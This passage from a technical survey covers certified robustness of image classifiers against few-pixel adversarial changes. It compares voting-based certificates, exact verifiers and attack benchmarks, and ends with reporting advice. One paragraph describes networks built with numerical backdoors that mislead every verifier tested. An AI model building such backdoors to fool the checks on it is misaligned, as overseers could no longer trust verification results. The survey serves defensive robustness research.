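| 30 | 94.7% | 7 |
| 45 | 96.7% | 8 |
| 70 | 98.2% | 6 |
| 100 | 98.8% | 4 |

On ImageNet, Levine and Feizi used partial copies that each showed 1,000 of an image's 50,176 pixels, or 2%. The classifier was right on 61% of 400 test images. The median certificate was 16 pixels over all the test images, but misclassified images lower this figure a lot, and the median over the correctly classified ones was 33. The formula allows at most 34 at this setting, so for half of the correctly classified images, the base classifier gave the correct answer on more than 98% of the copies. A better base classifier would barely enlarge these certificates. Showing fewer pixels would enlarge them, but accuracy fell to 52.8% when 500 were shown.

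### Counting each rival's votes

In their experiments, Levine and Feizi assume that every vote the leading class doesn't get goes to a single rival. *Almost Tight L0-norm Certified Robustness of Top-k Predictions against Adversarial Perturbations* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2020) estimates the vote shares of all classes together. Suppose the correct class has 80% of the vote on an MNIST digit with 45 pixels shown, and no rival has more than 4%. Ignoring sampling error, the single-rival assumption certifies six pixels, while using the actual lead of at least 76 points certifies eight.

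Jia and colleagues also tighten the formula by rounding the estimated limits to the nearest possible value in the favourable direction, since a class's true share must be a whole number of copies divided by C(*d*, *e*). They found that this rounding made a negligible difference on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, so nearly all the improvement comes from the better estimates. With five pixels changed, the share of images correctly classified and certified rose from 61.0% to 63.6% on CIFAR-10 and from 58.6% to 60.8% on ImageNet.

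The benefit seems to be larger when copies show fewer pixels. With 25 pixels shown on MNIST, Levine and Feizi's median certificate was five pixels, while a later test of Jia and colleagues' version gave a median of ten. Presumably the wrong votes scatter over more classes when fewer pixels are visible. The later test also used ten times as many copies, which accounts for some of the difference.

Jia and colleagues prove that their certificate is the largest that can be derived from the vote shares alone. For any larger budget, some base classifier would produce the same vote shares on the original image, but the certified label would lose or tie after an attack. Proving a larger certificate would require information about how the particular base classifier behaves.

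The method also extends to classifiers that return several labels, such as the three most likely ones. To push the correct label out of the top three, an attacker must lift three rivals above it, dividing the affected votes among them. Suppose the correct class has 70% of the vote and three rivals have 10% each, with eight pixels changed and Δ = 0.378. The correct class keeps at least 32.2%, while the rivals together reach at most 67.8%. At least one rival therefore has no more than 22.6%, and the correct label stays in the top three. It might not stay first, because its lead of 60 points is less than the required 75.6.

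The correct label provably stayed in the top three for 78.0% of CIFAR-10 images and 69.2% of ImageNet images when five pixels were changed. Converting an ℓ2 certificate from Gaussian smoothing into a pixel count gave only 0.4% and 9.0%. When the guarantee covers several top labels, the bound is within one pixel of the best possible.

### Fixed sets of pixels

Random sampling is unnecessary if the classifier votes over a small, fixed set of partial images. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2023), in *Provable Robustness Against a Union of ℓ0 Adversarial Attacks*, divide the pixels into non-overlapping sets and train a separate small network on each, so a changed pixel can alter only one vote. If 40 of 60 networks vote for the correct class and 15 for its strongest rival, changing 12 pixels can at worst make the result 28 to 27, so the certificate covers 12 pixels. It holds with certainty because all 60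 votes can be counted. It also covers an attacker who alters the same pixels in the training images.

This calculation doesn't use the five votes for other classes. Hammoudeh and Lowd use such votes in a run-off, in which every network votes for whichever of the two leading classes it scores higher. An attacker must either keep the original winner out of the run-off or get a rival into it that can win. Whichever takes fewer pixels determines the certificate. The run-off raised the median certificate from 9 to 12 pixels on MNIST and from 11 to 13 on CIFAR-10.

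Neighbouring pixels carry much the same information, so Hammoudeh and Lowd give each network every *T*-th pixel across the whole image. On CIFAR-10, this raised the share of certified images by up to 15.6 percentage points compared with dividing the pixels at random.

The best results came from 60 networks on MNIST and 115 on CIFAR-10, so each network saw about 13 or 9 pixels respectively. On MNIST, randomised ablation with 15 pixels shown was about as accurate as the fixed sets (86.1% against 87.2%), but its median certificate was zero, compared with 12 for the fixed sets. This is probably because a network that always receives the same evenly spaced pixels learns to use them well, while the single network in ablation must classify images from any random selection. The architectures and voting rules also differed.

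### Certified pixels, accuracy and cost

| Data | Method | Median certified pixels | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Ablation, Levine and Feizi | 8 | 96.7% |
| MNIST | Ablation, Jia and colleagues | 10 | 93.1% |
| MNIST | Fixed sets with run-off | 12 | 87.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | Ablation, Levine and Feizi | 7 | 78.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | Ablation, Jia and colleagues | 10 | 64.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | Fixed sets with run-off | 13 | 62.4% |
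| ImageNet | Ablation, Levine and Feizi | 16 | 61.0% |

Ordinary networks of the same kinds reach about 99% on MNIST, 93% on CIFAR-10 and 76% on ImageNet, so the loss of accuracy is small on digits but severe on photographs. The table understates the accuracy of fixed sets because it lists them at their largest certificates. When Hammoudeh and Lowd tuned both methods for a median certificate of ten pixels, fixed sets reached 75.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and ablation reached 64.7%.

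On a desktop computer with one graphics card, certifying a CIFAR-10 image took 5.4 seconds with ablation, which classified 100,000 copies, and 0.007 seconds with fixed sets. Training was about ten times slower with fixed sets at these settings. Hammoudeh and Lowd give no results for ImageNet.

A classifier that doesn't vote has done slightly better on MNIST than those that do. Pal, Vidal and Sulam (2024), in *Certified Robustness against Sparse Adversarial Perturbations via Data Localization*, learn labelled boxes that set a lower and an upper limit for every pixel. The distance from an image to a box is the number of pixels outside their limits, and the image gets the label of the nearest box. Changing one pixel changes any distance by at most one, so if the nearest box is at distance 10 and the nearest box with another label is at distance 37, changing 13 pixels can't alter the label. The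 median certificate was 13 pixels on MNIST and 22 on Fashion-MNIST, where Levine and Feizi's method reached 16. Pal and colleagues found such boxes hard to learn for more complicated images.

Work from 2025 and 2026 has made progress on related problems. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) replaces most of the sampling in randomised smoothing with a direct calculation. This cuts the computation per image almost tenfold, but the guarantees cover changes of bounded ℓ2 size, not changes to a bounded number of pixels. *CertMask* (2025) certifies classifiers against adversarial patches by masking parts of the image. *EnsembleSHAP* (2026) explains the predictions of classifiers that vote over random parts of the input, and also gives certified detection of patches. On ImageNet-100, its certified detection rate was 86% for one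 patch and 63% for up to five.

### Compared with verifying an ordinary network

These certificates apply to the voting classifier, not to the base network used alone. *Position* (2025), which argues that certified robustness does not yet amount to security, describes randomised smoothing in general as turning the model into a smoothed classifier and certifying that classifier. Anyone with a network already in use must therefore replace it, usually after training a new base classifier on partial images. Deng and colleagues object mainly to the computation needed to run the voting classifier. A verifier such as FocusBranch or CoVerD may need minutes for one certificate, but the network still makes each prediction in a single pass. Randomised ablation needs thousands of passes for every prediction, even without a certificate. Fixed sets reduce this to around a hundred passes through small networks.

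The voting methods reach larger budgets, with median certificates of 8 to 12 pixels. On one convolutional MNIST network, FocusBranch certified 67 of 100 test images for five pixels and 55 for six, so its median certificate was at least six pixels. The verifier explains only part of this gap, because the voting classifiers are also harder to fool. At five pixels, FocusBranch certified every correctly classified image that had no known adversarial example, so the network's robust accuracy on those 100 images was exactly 67%, and a better verifier could not have raised it.

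This is clearer on CIFAR-10. With 180 fixed sets, Hammoudeh and Lowd certified 41.6% of test images against any change to 24 pixels. The best of Zhong and Liu's sparsely trained networks classifies at most 46.7% correctly under 20-pixel attacks, though it is much more accurate on unaltered images, at about 90%. The vote therefore provides a guarantee against 20 changed pixels for about two images in five, while published verification results for ordinary CIFAR-10 networks stop at three pixels.

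The vote does not help find the smallest attack. When the lead is too small for a certificate, the calculation produces no adversarial image, and there may not be one, because the bound assumes that every affected copy switches to the strongest rival. For Levine and Feizi's MNIST classifier, the median certificate was 8 pixels, while the attack they tried needed a median of 31, even though they counted abstentions as successes. A mixed-integer solver can find the exact minimum for a small ordinary network, but encoding a vote over 4 × 10⁷³ copies is impractical.

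## How close attacks come to the true minimum

Running attacks and proofs on the same images shows the gap between their bounds on the minimum perturbation. Most published comparisons with exact minima use the ℓ1 or ℓ∞ norm. For pixel counts, the 2026 results from FocusBranch, Deng and colleagues' few-pixel verifier, are exact for three changed pixels on one small network but give only a wide range for five or six.

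### Exact minima under ℓ1 and ℓ∞

In 2017, Carlini and colleagues compared the sizes of the perturbations found by Carlini and Wagner's attack with the exact minima that the verifier Reluplex found on a small MNIST network. In the ℓ∞ searches that finished, the average gap was about 12% for both the ordinary network and an adversarially trained version. In the ℓ1 searches, it was about 6% on the adversarially trained network, but too few searches finished on the ordinary network to give a useful average.

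In many cases the gap was much larger, with the true minimum 30–40% smaller than the attack's result. For the digit 9, the ℓ∞ minima on the adversarially trained network were 21–47% smaller. Gradient descent had started in the wrong direction and settled in a local minimum, often for most of the wrong labels. Random starting steps barely helped, but a small step towards the known minimum was enough for gradient descent to reach it. Repeating an attack, or aiming it at several labels, therefore adds less assurance than it would if the runs failed independently.

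The attack still estimated the difference between the two networks well. On the 35 ℓ∞ cases that Reluplex finished for both, adversarial training raised the average exact minimum from 0.039 to 0.165, a factor of 4.2. The attack alone would have given a factor of 4.3.

Tjeng and colleagues compared exact search with PGD at fixed ℓ∞ budgets. The table covers four MNIST networks with the same architecture, each trained for the budget shown. Its figures are derived from their published error rates on the 10,000 test images and exclude images the network misclassified before any attack.

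| Largest change per pixel | Vulnerable images | Found by PGD | Missed by PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 249 | 222 | 27 (11%) |
| 0.2 | 645 | 531 | 114 (18%) |
| 0.3 | 1,439 | 1,130 | 309 (21%) |
| 0.4 | 2,285 | 1,309 | 976 (43%) |

PGD mostly failed on images whose minimum perturbation was only just within the budget. Such an image probably has few adversarial examples within reach, so a random starting point is less likely to lead to one. Tjeng and colleagues started PGD only once per image in this analysis, and more starts would have found some of the missing examples. They also point out that someone could train a network so that the minimum perturbations for many images fall just below the budget, which would make it look more robust under PGD than it is.

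The pattern probably holds for pixel counts too, although these percentages do not carry over. Suppose exactly one set of five pixels fools the network on an MNIST digit. An attack with a budget of five has to find that set among 2.4 trillion, while an attack with a budget of six can use any of the 779 six-pixel sets that contain it. Because pixel counts are whole numbers, many images can also share a minimum exactly equal to the budget.

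### Attacks and proofs on one MNIST network

Deng and colleagues ran attacks and FocusBranch on 100 images for bfc1, a fully connected MNIST network with 1,000 neurons. The network misclassified one image. The table groups the other 99 by what is known about them at each pixel budget.

| Pixel budget *k* | Known attack | Undecided | Certified | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 0 | 91 | 91% |
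| 4 | 17 | 1 | 81 | 81–82% |
| 5 | 31 | 21 | 47 | 47–68% |
| 6 | 40 | 46 | 13 | 13–59% |

The table also gives the exact minimum for at least 22 images. Nine images have a known attack at four pixels but none at three, and FocusBranch certified all nine at three, so their minimum is exactly four. Another 14 have a known attack at five pixels but none at four. FocusBranch certified at least 13 of these at four, so the minimum for those it certified is exactly five.

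The upper end of the range falls from 91% to 59% because attackers can do more with six pixels than with three. The lower end falls much faster because the proofs take too long. A digit image has about 130 times as many sets of six pixels as sets of five, and the bounds on the margin get looser as more pixels may change. Every undecided image timed out. The limit was 30 minutes per image, and FocusBranch also stopped early if its estimated running time exceeded an hour. More computing time could therefore raise the lower end, and better attacks could reduce the upper end.

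The width of the range depends on the verifier and the network. Even with Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen's improved bounds, CoVerD certified only nine images for five pixels and two for six, which would have given ranges of 9–68% and 2–59%. With FocusBranch, the range at six pixels was 55–62% for one convolutional MNIST network but 4–47% for one trained on Fashion-MNIST.

Even the 91% is exact only for these 100 images. If they are a random sample, the network's robust accuracy on similar digits is between roughly 84% and 95%, allowing only for sampling error.

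The published tables do not show how many of these attacks were missed by σ-zero, the gradient attack that Deng and colleagues ran first. Deng and colleagues removed images for which σ-zero, FocusBranch at a smaller budget, or an earlier verifier had found an adversarial example, and the tables do not separate these cases. Separating them would require σ-zero's own result for each image. So although the certified images and the timeouts add up to the number of images without a known attack in every row, FocusBranch may still have found attacks that σ-zero missed.

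### Distance from the best known attack

Exact minima are unavailable for most networks, so benchmarks compare attacks with one another. Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024), in *AttackBench*, tested 102 implementations of 20 gradient attacks, allowing each a total of 2,000 forward and backward passes per image. For each image, they took the smallest perturbation that any attack found as an estimate of the minimum. An attack's score, called its optimality, is

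$$\frac{\rho B - A}{\rho B - A^\star},$$

where ρ is the network's ordinary accuracy, *A* is the area under the attack's curve of robust accuracy against budget, and *A*\* is the same area for the best known results. *B* is the smallest budget at which those best results fool the network on every image.

Suppose the best known attacks on three images change 2, 4 and 6 entries, and the attack under test changes 3, 4 and 9. The network classifies all three images correctly, so ρ is 1. *B* is 6, and the areas are 4 for the best known results and 4.33 for the attack under test, so that attack scores 83%. If the true minima were 2, 3 and 5, the attack would score 60% by the same formula, and the best known results would score 80%.

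The table shows AttackBench's ℓ0 results for four attacks, averaged over five CIFAR-10 networks and four ImageNet networks. VFGA is a fast greedy attack, PDPGD is a gradient method designed for several norms, and PGD-ℓ0 is Croce and Hein's version of PGD for sparse changes.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 success | CIFAR-10 optimality | ImageNet success | ImageNet optimality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ-zero | 100% | 98.4% | 100% | 99.8% |
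| VFGA | 94.4% | 80.2% | 63.6% | 71.2% |
| PGD-ℓ0 | 100% | 66.7% | 100% | 39.2% |
| PDPGD | 99.5% | 39.3% | 100% | 53.6% |

An attack counts as successful here however many changes it makes, so PGD-ℓ0 can succeed on every image and still score poorly. Its score may also be worse because AttackBench appears to measure distance by counting changed entries, whereas Croce and Hein count whole pixels.

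σ-zero's scores do not show that it comes within 2% of the true minimum. Only five attacks supplied the best known ℓ0 results (FMN, with 85.3% on CIFAR-10, was the fifth), and σ-zero was much the strongest, so the benchmark largely compares it with itself. Three of AttackBench's authors also developed σ-zero. The benchmark leaves out Sparse-RS and other searches without gradients, and exact search too. Random search matters because Sparse-RS far outperformed the gradient attack Sparse-PGD on networks trained against it. *Adversarial Frontiers*, the 2026 benchmark by Scionis and colleagues, also relies on attacks, so its results are likewise upper bounds on robustness.

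The best known result can be far from the optimum, as Zhong and Liu showed on ImageNet-100 when their patch attack beat their scattered-pixel attacks within the same pixel budget. Small networks such as bfc1, where the minimum is proven for 22 images, would give a stricter test, although an attack that does well on them may do worse on a large network.

AttackBench also found large differences between implementations of the same attack. On CIFAR-10, the original code for ℓ1-APGD scored 90.9%, but the version in the ART library scored about 26%. ART restarts the attack five times by default and uses up the permitted passes before trying smaller budgets. Cinà and colleagues found five programming errors, one of which crashed the ℓ0 version of FMN in another library. Many attacks return the last adversarial image they reach, even if an earlier one was closer to the original, so AttackBench stores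 the closest one.

### Rounding errors in proofs

A proof depends on the accuracy of the software that produced it. Computers store most numbers with limited precision and round the result of each operation, so the order in which numbers are added can change the result. In double precision, working from left to right, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ gives 0, whereas 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 gives 1.

Verifiers usually prove properties of the network as an exact mathematical function. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) argue in *No Soundness in the Real World* that the deployed network is a different function, because hardware and software can change the precision or order of operations, sometimes from one run to the next. They built networks with backdoors that detect these numerical details and change the network's answers, and these networks misled every verifier they tested. A proof in exact arithmetic would not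 help, because the deployed network would still round. An ordinary network is at risk mainly when its margin is so close to zero that rounding can change the sign.

Complete verifiers are particularly vulnerable to rounding error because they certify images right up to the limit. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) compares MIPVerify, a complete verifier by Tjeng and colleagues, with CROWN, which uses bound propagation. MIPVerify certified all 32 test images and also a set of images constructed to lie at the edge of what it would certify. CROWN certified 29 of the 32 and none of the constructed images. Its looser bounds led it to certify fewer test images but gave it some protection against rounding error, though a specially built network could still fool it.

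Rounding can also invalidate a certificate. Tobler and colleagues describe a network with one input *x* and two outputs, *tx* and −*tx*, where *t* is about 10⁻³⁸. Its answer changes as soon as *x* changes sign, so it has no robustness near zero. An earlier certifier calculated that the network's margin could not change, because rounding had reduced a tiny positive number to 0. Tobler and colleagues' own certifier, whose code they formally verified, gives a small positive limit on the change instead.

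FocusBranch certifies a case as soon as its lower bound on the margin is above zero, so even certificates that need no mixed-integer solver depend on that bound being computed accurately. Requiring the bound to exceed a small positive threshold would guard against ordinary rounding errors, but not against a network built to exploit them.

Proving properties of the program that actually runs would close this gap, but current tools do this poorly. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) tested eight general software verifiers on 912 problems involving neural-network code. Depending on how it modelled mathematical functions, the best verifier, CBMC, gave 354 to 375 correct answers and 25 to 121 wrong ones, all of them false alarms. Another verifier, PeSCo, wrongly declared 10 to 27 problems safe.

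### Faulty code and mismatched counts

A correct method can also give false certificates if its code has a mistake. Deng and colleagues found that the auto_LiRPA library certified some images for which few-pixel attacks were already known. Its ℓ0 routine assumes values between 0 and 1 whatever limits the user gives, but many networks take inputs standardised by subtracting an average and dividing by a measure of spread.

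Suppose standardisation turns the range from 0 to 1 into −2 to 2, so that a mid-grey pixel has the value 0. Darkening the pixel can lower its value by 2, but the faulty routine treats 0 as the minimum. If the pixel has weight 1 in the margin, the routine's estimate of how far the attacker can reduce the margin is too low by 2.

The known attacks exposed this fault, because an image cannot have both a valid certificate and an adversarial example within the same budget. Running a verifier on images with known attacks is therefore a simple test of its code. Deng and colleagues skipped those images to save time, so their main results do not include this test of FocusBranch.

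A certificate and an attack can also appear to contradict each other because they count different things. If a colour image has a certificate for five entries and an attack that changes three pixels, both can be correct, because each pixel has three entries. The entry-wise minimum is then between six and nine. On CIFAR-10, Deng and colleagues avoided this problem by taking the known attacks from Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen, who count pixels, instead of using σ-zero, which counts entries.

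### How to report sparse robustness

A single success rate leaves out most of what a reader needs to judge a network's sparse robustness. A useful report would include the following:

- The budget, whether it counts pixels or colour values, and any amplitude cap.
- The number of images the network misclassifies without an attack, the number with a known attack, the number certified and the number undecided. For bfc1 at five pixels, these are 1, 31, 47 and 21 out of 100.
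- Results at several budgets, because an attack can do well at one and badly at another.
- The attacks used, with their code versions, numbers of steps and restarts, and which attack succeeded on each image. At least one should work without gradients. The adversarial images themselves let others check the results.
- The verifier and solver, their versions and numerical tolerances, the time limit and the hardware. The smallest margin bound behind any certificate shows how much rounding error it can withstand.
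- The way the network scales its inputs and the precision at which it runs, since both can affect whether a certificate applies to the deployed network.

If no verifier can handle the network, the result should say "at most 60% robust accuracy under these attacks" rather than "60% robust accuracy".
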